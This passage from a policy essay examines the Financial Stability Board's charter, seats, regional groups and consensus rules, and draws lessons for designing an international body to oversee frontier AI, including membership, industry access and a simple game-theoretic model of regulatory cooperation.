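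The catch-all task also let the FSB take on projects that no article of the Charter mentions, such as the legal entity identifier. This is a code for each party to a financial transaction, and it helps authorities trace exposures in groups like Lehman, which had thousands of subsidiaries. The G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's plan for the identifier in June 2012, according to *Financial Stability Board reports to G20 Leaders on financial regulatory reform progress* (2012). By the end of January 2013, a separate committee of regulators had taken over the project.

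The FSB gave up any power over its members in exchange for this speed and flexibility. Bailey wrote in the *Annual Report 2025* that a review of the G20 reforms had found that implementation was slowing.

The FSB also depends on the attention of the G20, whose presidency passes to a different country each year. The FSB (2025) named digitalization and climate change as examples of the global challenges behind its 2025 priorities. In its 2026 program, it named digitalization, the growth of non-bank finance, and the modernization of regulation and supervision. Between those years, the G20 presidency passed from South Africa to the United States, whose government Jones (2025) of Reuters described as keen on easing regulation. When the Plenary approved the 2026 program, it included "key deliverables for the United States G20 Presidency", according to the FSB.

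One deliverable was a set of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official who chairs the FSB committee responsible, said members had worked on an accelerated timeframe and called the final report "a US G20 deliverable" (CFOtech Asia). By late November, the year's reports to the G20 had covered AI, stablecoins and ways to modernize rulebooks, according to *Q&A*, an interview with the FSB's secretary general, John Schindler (Wood, 2026).

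The shift was real but limited. Non-bank finance and cross-border payments were priorities in both years, and the secretariat still discussed climate risk with outsiders in 2025–26. In the FSB speech *Multilateralism, Utopia, and the Financial Stability Board* (July 2026), Schindler said that the FSB had experienced "a change in consensus", not a collapse of cooperation. He attributed such changes to the finance ministries, which bring their governments' priorities to the FSB. He has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the work programs mostly support it.

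The FSB can also work on a G20 request for years without meeting the G20's goals. The G20 asked it in 2020 for a plan to make cross-border payments faster and cheaper, and the FSB was still working on it six presidencies later. In October 2025, the FSB warned that the world would probably miss the G20's targets for the end of 2027. Twenty-nine jurisdictions have since agreed to draw up their own action plans.

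### Choosing an objective for an AI body

Financial stability works as a shared objective because each member can suffer from another's failure. Governments that disagree about taxes, welfare or democracy can still want foreign banks to be sound. But Schindler said in his speech that a country with closed capital markets might reasonably see no need for common rules. An objective for AI should therefore name harms that cross borders even when a country's market is closed to foreign AI companies.

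Preventing catastrophic misuse meets this condition well. Someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack another country's power grid, and few governments would want private groups to have that ability. Testers can also measure some of the relevant skills before release. But many governments want offensive cyber tools for themselves and will be reluctant to discuss capabilities that their intelligence services value. The objective would probably have to exclude state and military use, which would leave out a large part of the danger.

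Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. No government would benefit from this, so in principle the shared interest in preventing it is even stronger. But people disagree about how likely it is and what would count as a warning. Financial supervisors also disagree about risk, but they can draw on records of past bank failures. The remedies would also be contentious, because the leading country could lose its lead by slowing down a dangerous line of development.

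An objective that included wider social harm would cover job losses, discrimination, disinformation and the concentration of wealth. These problems matter to more people today, and they may be the main reason for many countries without an AI industry to attend. But governments disagree about what to do about them. For example, one government may see a restriction on political content as protection while another sees it as censorship. A board with this objective would spend much of its time on disputes that testing and technical comparison cannot settle.

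The best mandate would probably cover both misuse and loss of control, for instance "preventing severe cross-border harm from frontier AI models". Both risks involve the same few developers and call for overlapping responses, such as delaying a release, restricting access or withdrawing a model. Hassabis's proposed standards body would also cover both. Social harms would stay with national governments and the UN's Dialogue on AI. This would weaken the body's legitimacy, because most of the countries left waiting for help with jobs or discrimination are not building the models. A catch-all task like the FSB's would let members add a subject later, once they agreed on what they wanted.

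The FSB's work on AI shows how much a narrow objective leaves out. Despite Bailey's appeal to governments over frontier models, the FSB says it is looking only at steps "within its mandate and expertise". It has since finalized 12 sound practices, listed on its *Governance* page, for financial institutions that use AI. Another body would have to decide whether a developer should release a model.

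### A sponsor, a host and something to coordinate

The G20 is the obvious sponsor, since its members include the United States, China and the European Union, and its leaders can instruct their ministries. The G7 would agree more easily but lacks China. The UN includes nearly every country, so it would struggle to create a small body that handles sensitive information. But a G20 board could not have started in 2026 without the support of the American administration, which had signaled its opposition to global governance of AI.

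Rotating presidencies would also do more damage in AI than in finance. Developers release new models every few months, so several generations could appear during one year under an uninterested presidency. The founders could protect the body's essential work, particularly assessing new models and exchanging incident reports, by making it a permanent duty in the charter. They could also keep funding separate from the presidency, as the FSB does. A G20 chair can steer the FSB's agenda for a year, but the BIS pays the salaries under a five-year budget framework.

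Finding an AI equivalent of the BIS would be hard. The BIS belongs to central banks, earns its own income from banking services and already had legal immunities in Switzerland that it could extend to the FSB. Immunities could matter even more for AI, because a secretariat that held test results on dangerous capabilities would need protection from lawsuits and court orders. This favors an existing international organization as host. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has staff who work on AI policy, but China is not a member. A UN agency would include China but would have to follow UN procedures. The BIS has the money and the experience, but the central banks that own it would reasonably question why they should pay for work on biological weapons.

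The secretariat would cost little to run. An office of the FSB's size might be enough if national institutes tested the models and the secretariat only compared their results, although engineers who understand frontier models earn more than most officials. Governments could fund it. Funding from developers would create the conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues see in an industry-funded American regulator.

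A harder problem is that an AI board would lack the kind of established organizations that the FSB could coordinate from its first day. The Basel Committee had been writing bank standards for 35 years, and national supervisors could apply them. An AI board would start with safety institutes that mostly cannot give orders, technical standards organizations with little experience of catastrophic risk, and the developers' own safety policies. Writing standards would be most of its job, whereas Article 2(3) permits the FSB to write them only as an exception and under conditions.

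The FSB's work on resolution, the handling of failing firms, is an encouraging precedent because it shows that an international standard can come before the national powers needed to apply it. The FSB wrote the standard, and countries then changed their laws to fit it. In January 2013 the FSB found such reforms under way in many jurisdictions, with significant work remaining. The reforms needed finance ministries that could draft the bills and had just paid for the bank rescues, and even then progress was slow. The *Annual Report 2025* still lists insufficient legal powers and incomplete funding arrangements among the gaps. An AI board would need ministries from the start, because a board made up only of testing institutes would have no member able to take a bill to parliament.

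### Acting before or after a crisis

The leaders who gave the FSB its mandate had just spent vast sums rescuing banks, and they accepted obligations that some of them had avoided before. An AI body would have to win similar promises from governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth and power, and would have to do so before any comparable disaster. On this view the FSB is a poor guide, because advocates of an AI body could copy its charter without having the fear that made countries sign up to it.

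Advocates can reply that the G20 built on an existing body in 2009. The Financial Stability Forum already had a set of recommendations and members who knew one another, so the G20 could add members, tasks and commitments within months. An AI forum set up now, even a weak one, could later be strengthened in the same way.

The history supports this reply only in part. Governments did not create the Forum on foresight alone, since it was a response to the Asian crisis. The FSB's later growth also came in response to a crisis. Its members rewrote the Charter in 2012, after a call from G20 leaders who met during the euro area's debt crisis, and that text is still in force. The FSB thought it might consider the fee and the separate immunities in calmer times, but it never got either. A weak AI forum would probably stay weak until something went badly wrong.

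It could still be useful in the meantime. When the FSB began asking its members about Mythos, it already had a main committee for monitoring risks, headed by the Canadian central bank governor, Tiff Macklem. He said officials had "work to do" to judge the danger against others such as private credit and the energy crisis, Claims Journal reported. Without the FSB, those officials would have had to find one another before they could share what they knew.

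The Forum's example is more reassuring if the first AI disaster comes from misuse than if it comes from loss of control. Misuse may well begin with smaller incidents, such as a damaging cyberattack that stops short of catastrophe, and these could prompt governments to create an oversight body, as the Asian crisis prompted them to create the Forum. Loss of control might give no such warning, or the first serious case might be impossible to reverse. The G20 could repair the Forum's weaknesses because the financial system survived 2008. For loss of control, governments would need to agree on the stronger commitments in advance, for example by deciding now which test results would oblige them to meet and what they would ask developers to stop doing.

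## Who sits at the table

A government's promise to act on an alarming test result has value only if the officials who make it can carry it out at home. The FSB's membership rules aim to bring such officials together. Its members are public authorities, not countries. Lombardi points out that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve are both members, and no single delegate speaks for the United States.

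### Seats and rank

Article 5 of the FSB's Charter opens membership to authorities responsible for financial stability, such as finance ministries, central banks and regulators. International financial institutions such as the IMF can also join, and so can international groupings of regulators, standard-setters and central bankers. The Plenary decides whom to admit.

At the end of March 2026 the FSB had 70 member institutions, from 25 jurisdictions (counting the European Union as one) and ten international bodies. The jurisdictions are the same as in 2009, namely the G20 members plus Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. South Africa is the only African member. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page, the Plenary has 59 representatives from the jurisdictions, six from financial institutions such as the IMF, and eight from standard-setting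 and central bank bodies.

Article 11 ties the number of seats to the size of a jurisdiction's economy, its financial market activity and its "national financial stability arrangements", meaning roughly how it divides the work among agencies. The article contains no formula. In practice jurisdictions have between one and three seats, and the current FSB membership list has these delegates for the United States, China and Singapore:

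| Jurisdiction | Finance ministry | Central bank | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treasury (under secretary) | Federal Reserve (vice chair for supervision) | Securities and Exchange Commission (chairman) |
| China | Ministry of Finance (vice minister) | People's Bank of China (governor) | National Financial Regulatory Administration (minister) |
| Singapore | No seat | Monetary Authority of Singapore (managing director) | Same official |

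Singapore's central bank is also its financial regulator, so one official can speak for nearly the whole system. Hong Kong is the only other jurisdiction with a single seat. Even three seats leave out some important agencies, such as the American deposit insurer, which winds up failed banks. Article 18 partly solves this by letting a member send another agency from its jurisdiction to a standing committee.

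Extra seats give a jurisdiction more expertise in the room and more chances to speak, but no extra votes, because the Plenary decides by consensus. Under the FSB's procedural guidelines (2021), one authority from each multi-seat jurisdiction sits in the back row, with full rights to take part, and delegates can swap places when the topic changes. Members still care about front-row seats. When the European Central Bank's supervisory arm gained one in 2016, France, Germany and Italy had to take turns giving one up.

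Article 10 sets a minimum rank. A central bank must send its governor or the governor's immediate deputy, a regulator its head or immediate deputy, and a finance ministry a deputy minister or deputy head. Officials at that level can usually commit their institutions, but members do not always send them. In his July 2026 speech at the FSB, Schindler complained of a tendency to "delegate down to the lowest level that will be accepted". In March 2026 the US Treasury's representative was a deputy under secretary, which looks lower than the article intends. An under secretary has since taken the seat.

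The FSB depends on its members' legal powers because it has none of its own. Lombardi describes a process in which members agree on a diagnosis and then each respond within their own mandate. A central bank governor who accepts in the Plenary that banks need more capital can go home and start changing the rules, whereas an adviser or a researcher could only recommend the change.

Including the standard-setting bodies works in a similar way. Their heads took part in Mario Draghi's working group on the crisis, so they could take its conclusions straight back to their committees. Discussions at the FSB also changed what some of them worked on. Securities regulators, who had cared mainly about protecting investors, came to see that badly valued assets could endanger the whole system. Some delegates represent both a country and a standard-setter. Fabio Panetta, for example, is governor of the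 Bank of Italy and chairs the international committee on payment systems.

### The countries outside

Most countries have no seat on the FSB, so in 2011 it set up six Regional Consultative Groups to reach them. The groups cover Europe, Asia, the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. About 70 jurisdictions that are not FSB members take part, including Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam. According to the FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* page, members and non-members use the meetings to discuss risks and the FSB's plans, and to promote international standards in the region. An official from a member authority and one from a non-member co-chair each group. In the Americas, the co-chairs are a governor of the Federal Reserve and a deputy governor of the Bank of Jamaica.

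The FSB's regional consultative groups can give their views but take no part in the Plenary's decisions. Their non-member co-chairs can attend the Plenary and receive its papers at the same time as members. Everyone else in a group gets a selection of the papers within 14 days after the Plenary has met, when it may already have made its decision. Any member can object to sharing a document.

The regional groups have had some influence on the FSB's agenda. Pagliari reports that in their first meetings the Asian and African groups discussed the effects of Europe's debt crisis and volatile capital flows, both serious worries in those regions. The groups' co-chairs also joined FSB members in a group that identified reforms likely to hurt developing economies, and the FSB then studied those reforms with the IMF and the World Bank. Cases in which a regional group changed a standard are harder to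 find.

DFI's *High-Level Panel Demands Improvements in FSB Governance* (2011) records an early request for stronger representation of developing countries, made by an expert panel hosted by the Brookings Institution. After reviewing its representation, the FSB (2014) gave a second seat each to Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. These seats went to four finance ministries and the South African central bank, according to Central Banking's *FSB adds new emerging market members*. The FSB also gave the non-member co-chairs a standing invitation to the Plenary and promised non-members more places in working groups. The review added no new countries, but it gave more weight to emerging economies that were already members, which now hold 23 of the 59 jurisdictional seats.

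In 2020 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) finished a review of its regional groups. Central Banking's *FSB boosts role of regional groups in decision-making* reported that participants valued the meetings and that the FSB would involve the groups more in its core work.

### The argument over legitimacy

Helleiner warned in 2010 that most countries remained "rule takers", and that a backlash would probably follow if the FSB tried hard to enforce its members' rules on them. In *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*, from the campaigning coalition New Rules for Global Finance, Helleiner (2013) traced the principle back to Paul Martin, Canada's finance minister in 1999, who had argued that sovereign governments could not reasonably be expected to follow rules they had no part in making.

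The coalition's report also points out that developing countries may have a smaller stake in global finance, but they suffer disproportionately when regulation fails. Regulation can also hurt them. Critics feared that Basel III would reduce lending to emerging markets, and the FSB itself has acknowledged that some of its standards have unintended consequences for non-members.

Lombardi criticizes the balance of seats among members. In 2011 EU countries and institutions held 18 of the 54 seats for jurisdictions. Britain has since left the EU and other seats have been added, so the EU share is now 16 of 59. Lombardi also worried that a small secretariat would have to borrow analysts from the biggest members, which could then shape the agenda to their advantage.

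The case for a small club is that it can reach decisions. Tietmeyer wanted the Forum to produce results within a reasonable time, and its first chairman, Andrew Crockett, thought a "homogenous" membership might make it more effective. The New Rules report gives the further defense that financial markets and their regulators are concentrated in the member countries, which have to carry out most of the reforms. Pagliari, however, cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that the G7 kept the Forum small to control the financial agenda.

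Helleiner thinks the FSB could solve the problem of size by adopting the IMF's constituency system, in which groups of countries share a representative. In the meantime, he would give the regional groups' non-member co-chairs full membership and require the FSB to respond to the groups' recommendations. Some countries might refuse the obligations that come with membership, but he says nobody can know until the FSB invites them.

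The case for a small, like-minded membership is stronger on speed than on judgment. The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, discussed the warning signs before 2008 but did little about them, partly because its members thought alike. The FSB is also no longer very small, since 73 representatives are entitled to attend its Plenary. Adding six regional co-chairs would hardly make it unmanageable, so size does not explain why they still attend only as guests.

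### What banks get instead of a seat

No bank is a member of the FSB. Article 10 lets the chair invite people from the private sector to particular sessions of the Plenary, after consulting the members. Article 3 directs the FSB to consult widely, including with the private sector, when it develops strategic plans and standards. The 2012 revision added a structured process for public consultation on policy proposals.

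However, the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, has a seat alongside the public standard-setters. It is there because it writes accounting rules used in many countries, and it does not represent any company.

The FSB's formal consultation can be limited. In the year to March 2026, the FSB held one public consultation and published nine responses. In that period, its secretariat hosted 14 events that reached more than 170 industry participants and academics. Non-governmental organizations and trade unions also have access to such events, but firms and trade associations can afford to follow technical work year after year. According to Pagliari, financial companies have also taken part in task forces that helped develop the FSB's standards.

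This access raises the question of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests. Many scholars and journalists thought capture had contributed to lax rules before 2008. Helleiner argued in 2013 that the danger remained and had perhaps grown, because macroprudential regulators have to restrain markets during a boom, when banks are making money and want to be left alone. He pointed out that the Charter named the private sector among those to consult and possibly invite to the Plenary, but did not mention civil society.

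This is evidence of privileged access, but not of capture. Showing capture would require comparing draft standards with the final versions and with what the banks had asked for, which Helleiner does not do. The post-crisis Basel III reforms required banks to hold more and better capital, which suggests that they did not simply get their way, though they may still have won a weaker or later standard than regulators would otherwise have chosen. Helleiner wanted the FSB to publish agendas, attendance lists and minutes, and to disclose all its consultations with the private sector, which would at least make such influence easier to check.

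### Two countries, a club or everyone

The leading developers of frontier AI are mainly in the United States and China, so power over the technology is even more concentrated than power over finance. This strengthens one argument for a small membership, because those two governments would have to do most of the regulating. It also weakens one complaint against a small membership, that excluded countries end up applying rules they didn't help write. A bank supervisor in Kenya may end up applying Basel standards to local banks, but a Kenyan AI regulator would have no frontier developer to supervise.

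Kenyans could still be harmed by a model that someone else released. They could object that they bear a risk they had no say in, and inviting them to comment on the rules does little to address that objection. If a board made access to AI conditional on following its standards, as Altman's proposed forum would, Kenya would also have to follow rules that others wrote.

A body consisting only of the United States and China would include the governments that must act, and two parties can keep a secret more easily than 25. Slowing down a dangerous line of development may be impossible without a deal between them. But with no other members, any technical question could become a bargaining chip in their wider rivalry. Other governments would have little reason to trust the results, and those with their own AI laws, such as the EU, would act independently.

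Universal membership would make the body too open for confidential test results, as the UN's Dialogue on AI is. Grouping countries into constituencies, as the IMF does, would put fewer people at the table, but each representative would have to brief a dozen or more governments to speak for them properly, so the information would spread almost as widely.

A club of about the FSB's size, with a smaller core inside it, looks like the best compromise. The FSB has a similar core, the Steering Committee, which guides work between Plenary meetings. Central bankers from rich countries were widely thought to dominate it. In January 2012 the FSB enlarged the committee to include the executive branches of the five countries with the most systemically important financial sectors, along with those of the previous, current and next G20 chairs. An AI board could give the United States and China permanent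 places on such a committee and rotate the others.

The seat criteria would need to change. An AI version of Article 11 might count frontier development, computing capacity, the size of the market for AI and the powers of the national authority. The FSB includes Singapore and Switzerland because of their role in finance, although neither belongs to the G20. An AI body might include the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centers. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be a harder case. The FSB admits "jurisdictions" and gives Hong Kong a seat beside China, but Taiwan is absent from both its membership and its Asian group, a gap that a board dealing with chips could not easily ignore.

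Club members without frontier developers could still bargain with Washington and Beijing because they control access to their own markets. If the EU, India and Japan all refused to admit a model that had failed an agreed test, its developer would lose a lot of customers. This real influence over commercial releases partly answers the most serious objection to the club, which is that these members would have no leverage and the two governments could settle everything important elsewhere. The members would have much less influence over a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own country, and for that problem the two-country channel would matter more than the club.

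An AI oversight board would be more fragile than the FSB. Russia's authorities have agreed not to take part in FSB meetings for now, although they keep their seats, and the FSB has continued its work without them. An AI board could not do the same if the United States or China stayed away.

### Which agency would send the delegate

AI safety and security institutes are the obvious candidates for seats, since their staff understand the models and already work with one another. But most have no power over developers, so delegates who agreed that a model was dangerous would have to persuade someone else at home to act. The founders of the Financial Stability Forum faced a milder version of this problem and, according to Pagliari, included finance ministries partly to build political support for rules that supervisors would write.

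Governments give the relevant powers to different kinds of bodies. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. A rule that gave each country's AI institute a seat would therefore bring together officials with very unequal authority.

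The FSB's arrangement of up to three seats per member suits this situation. A large country could send a ministry that can propose laws, an agency that can restrict or delay a model, and its testing institute. The head of the institute would take the front seat when the board compared test results, and the head of the ministry would take it when the board discussed commitments. A small country could combine the roles in one agency, as Singapore does in finance. The technical standards organizations and the chair of the UN's scientific panel could sit beside the national representatives, as the Basel Committee and the IMF do in the FSB.

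An AI charter could go further than Article 5 and require each delegation to include an agency with legal power over frontier models. Few countries could meet that condition today, so a strict rule would leave the board with a handful of members. Founders could instead admit countries that promised to create or name such an agency within a few years. But countries that broke the promise might keep their seats. Helleiner noted that the FSB would struggle to expel a member without that member's agreement, because its Plenary works by consensus. It would be safer to give countries observer status until the agency exists, and full membership only then.

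Security services complicate the choice of who attends, because much of what governments know about AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons is secret, and the agencies that hold it will rarely want to meet with rivals. A central bank governor can usually decide what to tell the FSB about the banking system, but the head of an AI institute, however senior, may need an intelligence agency to clear their remarks.

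### Whether the companies can stay outside

Fay and Medhora would bring technology platforms into every Plenary discussion, and Bremmer and Suleyman would let AI companies sign agreements alongside states. The main argument for including companies is that they have most of the expertise. A board that set a safety threshold without them might choose one that was easy to game or impossible to measure.

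Before 2008, banks also knew more about their own business than their supervisors did. Governments concluded that they needed better information, but they did not offer banks a seat on the FSB. Expertise is a good reason to make a company explain what it does, but it does not entitle the company to help decide how strictly governments regulate it.

The comparison has a weak point. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records by law and employ many people who know how to read them, while AI officials often depend on a developer for both access to a model and help understanding it. If developers stayed away, the board might have little to discuss. The board could follow Article 10 and invite developers to present their results at a particular session, answer questions from officials and independent researchers, and leave before members decided anything. Members would still need laws that require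 disclosure, because invited developers could choose what to present.

Capture may be a greater danger in AI than in banking because there are so few leading developers. If they agree among themselves, officials who consult them will hear much the same answer from each. Their chief executives can also bypass the board's members and speak directly to national leaders, as the lunch with G7 leaders at Evian showed. Keeping companies out of the Plenary would not end that influence, so Helleiner's proposal to publish every contact with industry would be worth adopting from the start, with exceptions for security-sensitive details. Civil society groups should receive invitations on the same terms as companies.

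An AI oversight body could give a permanent seat to a private organization that writes technical standards, as the FSB does with the International Accounting Standards Board, provided that AI developers did not control the organization. Hassabis's proposed standards body might qualify if its founders kept industry money out of its standard-writing, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

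## How consensus is reached and when it holds

Article 9 of the FSB's Charter requires the Plenary to decide by consensus. The Charter does not define consensus or provide for a vote. In practice a proposal passes when no member maintains an objection, so any of the 70 member institutions could in principle stop it. Much of the FSB's procedure serves to find and settle objections before the Plenary meets.

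### From a committee to the Plenary

New work usually starts with the annual program, which the Plenary discusses before the end of each year. Members can suggest subjects there, as can the Steering Committee and the four standing committees, which deal with risks to the financial system, regulatory policy, implementation and the budget. The FSB's procedural guidelines limit each standing committee to 20 or 25 members to keep it effective.

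A standing committee can set up a working group of experts, mostly from member authorities, to study a problem and draft a text. A written mandate describes the group's task, explains why the subject matters for financial stability and sets an end date for the group. The Plenary has to endorse the mandate, so a member can oppose a project before drafting begins. Members can normally see one another's comments on the draft, with names attached. The last stage is a "fatal-flaw" review for problems that would make a member reject the text. This review can be as short as two weekdays.

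The Steering Committee meets at least four times a year and, under Article 12, prepares options for the Plenary. This gives its members a good deal of influence over the result. A member outside the committee can still object in the Plenary, but by then many other members may have accepted the text.

The Plenary meets in person only twice a year, so much of the bargaining happens elsewhere. In his July 2026 speech at the FSB, Schindler recalled a former chair who used to stress that the most important work took place between sessions, when colleagues could explore options candidly. He advised members who dislike a proposal to offer a different one. He said that people who make a proposal usually believe something needs doing, so they will accept another plan more readily than no plan. If he is right, objections will more often lead to a narrower text than to an outright refusal.

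Members receive the final documents at least eight weekdays before a Plenary meeting. The secretariat can also collect comments in writing, and it assumes that members who miss the deadline have none. A member that disagrees but does not want to block the decision can ask the secretariat to record the disagreement in the meeting summary, which the FSB does not publish.

These rules make it easy to go along with a decision. A small authority may stay silent because it has too few staff to read everything, and a reluctant government can let a text pass without having to defend it at home. Consensus in the Plenary is therefore weak evidence that every member will carry out the decision.

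The process is also slow. Even the accelerated report on AI in financial firms was due eleven months after the Plenary approved the program. In an emergency, the chair can call a video conference, normally on a week's notice. An AI board with the same process would struggle to rule on each new model.

### How the FSB lost its consensus on climate

The FSB's work on climate change is a hard test of Schindler's view that consensus has changed but cooperation has not collapsed. He left climate out of his list of current priorities.

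In July 2021, when G20 members wanted joint action, the FSB published a roadmap for dealing with the financial risks of climate change, such as losses from floods and storms. The roadmap covered companies' disclosures, data, the analysis of risks to the financial system, and the practices of regulators and supervisors. The FSB issued recommendations to supervisors in 2022, and climate risk was still among its priorities for 2025.

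Members clashed openly at an FSB meeting on 11 June 2025. Michael Kaplan, a senior US Treasury official, said that climate should be a focus only if there was proof of an imminent risk to financial stability. Officials from France, the Netherlands and Canada voiced dismay, and the meeting had to pause. This account comes from Bloomberg Tax's *US Draws Ire of France, Canada at Financial Stability Talks* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources.

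Five weeks later the FSB (2025) published an update to the roadmap. It reported that many members wanted more work, while some thought the work already done was sufficient. The FSB had no plans for significant new policy work on regulation and supervision. It would still help interested members share information, hold a workshop and conduct voluntary peer reviews. Any other climate project would need a place in the annual program, and the FSB (2026) program does not mention climate.

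The FSB explained the pause by saying that financial institutions, some of its members and some standard-setting bodies were already building climate risks into their frameworks. Reuters' *G20's financial watchdog lays out climate plan but presses pause amid divisions* (2025) linked the pause to a retreat by the United States, which had withdrawn from several other groups working on climate and finance. The June clash makes the American position the likelier cause, though the FSB's reference to "some members" suggests that the United States was not alone.

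The pause applied to new joint policy, so the 2022 recommendations remained in place. Other bodies also continued their climate work. The Basel Committee published a voluntary framework for banks' climate disclosures in June 2025, and its governing body told it to prioritize the financial effects of extreme weather. By September 2024, 17 FSB jurisdictions had added a set of international disclosure standards to their own requirements or were preparing to. Schindler is right that the FSB did not collapse, but its members kept working together on climate largely by agreeing to do less.

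Consensus protects existing agreements better than it protects work in progress. A government that changes its mind cannot easily repeal what the members have adopted, but it can refuse to renew a project. This would be a serious weakness for an AI board, whose members would have to keep studying new risks. Writing a permanent duty to study them into the charter would help only a little, because the FSB has a permanent duty to assess risks to the financial system, and its members still choose each year which risks to study.

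One remedy is to reverse the consensus rule for studies. An AI board could go ahead with a risk assessment unless every member opposed it, and keep ordinary consensus for standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the reversed rule for rulings in trade disputes, which take effect unless all members agree to reject them. A determined government could still obstruct the work, for instance by withholding data. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new judges, which required ordinary consensus.

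### Why regulators want a common rule

The climate example shows how agreement can break down. It is less obvious why governments agree on strict financial rules, since each could attract business with looser ones.

In *Regulating Capital* (2007), the political scientist David Andrew Singer uses domestic politics to explain why regulators seek international standards. A lenient regulator risks a financial crisis, while a strict one may cost its own industry business and draw complaints from legislators. In normal times the regulator can usually find a level of strictness that keeps both legislators and the industry reasonably content. After a shock, legislators want more safety but the industry still faces foreign competition, so there may be no national rule that satisfies both. An international standard solves this problem by imposing similar costs on foreign rivals.

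Singer's main example is the first Basel Accord, the 1988 agreement on bank capital. The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s had endangered large American banks, and Congress wanted them to hold more capital. The banks pointed to Japanese competitors that held less. In 1987 American regulators agreed on a common approach with the Bank of England, and Japan and other countries joined the following year.

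AI developers also argue that strict rules at home would help foreign rivals. On Singer's account, this argument could push a government toward an international standard, but only if voters or legislators were demanding more safety. Without that demand, the government can satisfy its developers by not regulating them.

### A two-state example

A simple example shows when a common rule will last. Two states each choose strict or lax rules without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one state's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

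| This state's choice | The other is strict | The other is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 1 |
| Lax | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose that a state gets 3 for being lax while the other is strict. If it expects the other to be strict, it does better by being strict too, because it then gets 4. If it expects the other to be lax, it does better by being lax, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The outcomes where both are strict and where both are lax are therefore stable, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do.

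Now suppose the lone lax state gets 5. Each state then does better with lax rules, whether the other is strict (5 against 4) or lax (2 against 1). Both choose lax rules and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had been strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be strict does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

The payoffs also determine how much trust a common rule requires. Let *x* be the payoff to a lone lax state and *p* the probability that the other state will be strict. Strict rules bring an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and lax rules bring *xp* + 2(1 − *p*), so strict rules are better when *p* is greater than 1/(5 − *x*). If *x* is 3, a state needs to think the other is more likely than not to be strict. If *x* is 3.5, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. If *x* is 4, strict rules only match lax ones, even when the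 state is certain that the other will be strict.

Meetings and peer reviews can therefore make a difference when *x* is below 4, because they give each state reasons to expect the other to be strict. They do not help in the same way when *x* is 5, and the states then need a way to punish a breach. The simplest way is to keep dealing with each other.

If each state responds to a breach by being lax from then on, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the state values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If the other side needs two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to about 58 percent, so quick detection makes cooperation easier. But the punishment works only if it can hurt the state in later rounds, so a state that expects one breach to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear punishment.

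The real FSB has many more members, and their interests differ. Being the only country with lax rules might be worth 5 to one country and only 3 to the other. The first then chooses lax rules whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, does the same. One large state that gains enough from being the only lax one can therefore prevent a common rule, even if the other is willing to keep it.

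### What changes the payoff in finance

Contagion lowers the reward for lax regulation. Schindler argues that regulatory arbitrage also builds up risk where the rules are weakest, so a country with lax rules gains business but becomes the most likely place for the next failure. Its government may then have to pay for a rescue.

Access to foreign markets has a similar effect. A country with an important financial center can turn away foreign banks whose home supervision it considers inadequate. In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the political scientist Beth Simmons describes how a dominant center can set rules that other countries end up following. She asks whether those countries gain by copying the center's rule, and whether the center suffers if they do not. Lenders and customers tend to prefer well-capitalized banks, so other countries had a reason to copy the center's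 rule on bank capital. They had less reason to copy its rules against money laundering, because secrecy attracts deposits, so the center had to apply political pressure.

Daniel Drezner puts more weight on governments than on markets. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that international standards work when the great powers, which he defines by the size of their markets, agree. If they disagree, each recruits allies for its own standard. The history of the Financial Stability Forum supports his argument. Pagliari reports that the United States and others preferred that the forum discuss issues rather than take action, and quotes the scholar Randall Germain's judgment that it could move "no farther or faster than its most powerful member states".

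The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier is more skeptical about bodies of regulators in general. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he points out that regulators answer to their own governments and legislatures. They can cooperate easily when everyone gains, but have trouble when a rule creates winners and losers or when members have reason to cheat. The climate case fits his argument because American officials had taken part in the FSB's climate work for years, and their position changed when their government did.

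These accounts partly compete, since Simmons expects markets to do much of what Drezner attributes to governments. For the design of an AI board, however, they all suggest that procedures matter less than what the board's most powerful members stand to gain or lose.

### What changes it in AI

The possible reward for being lax is larger in AI than in banking. A country that skips safety testing while its rival tests carefully may release better models sooner and win customers around the world. It may also gain military and intelligence advantages, which lax bank regulation could hardly provide. Some officials think the first country to build far more capable systems could keep its lead permanently. A government that believes this will put the payoff from being lax at 5 or higher and will also doubt that its rival could punish it later.

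Accidents can also harm the lax country itself, which lowers the payoff from being lax alone. Criminals could use a poorly protected Chinese model against Chinese banks as well as American ones, and an AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous first of all to the country running it. If governments took that danger seriously, a country could do worse by being lax alone than by being lax along with the others. But governments act on the payoff they expect, and nobody has yet experienced a catastrophic loss of control. A board could influence those expectations with credible evidence about the risks.

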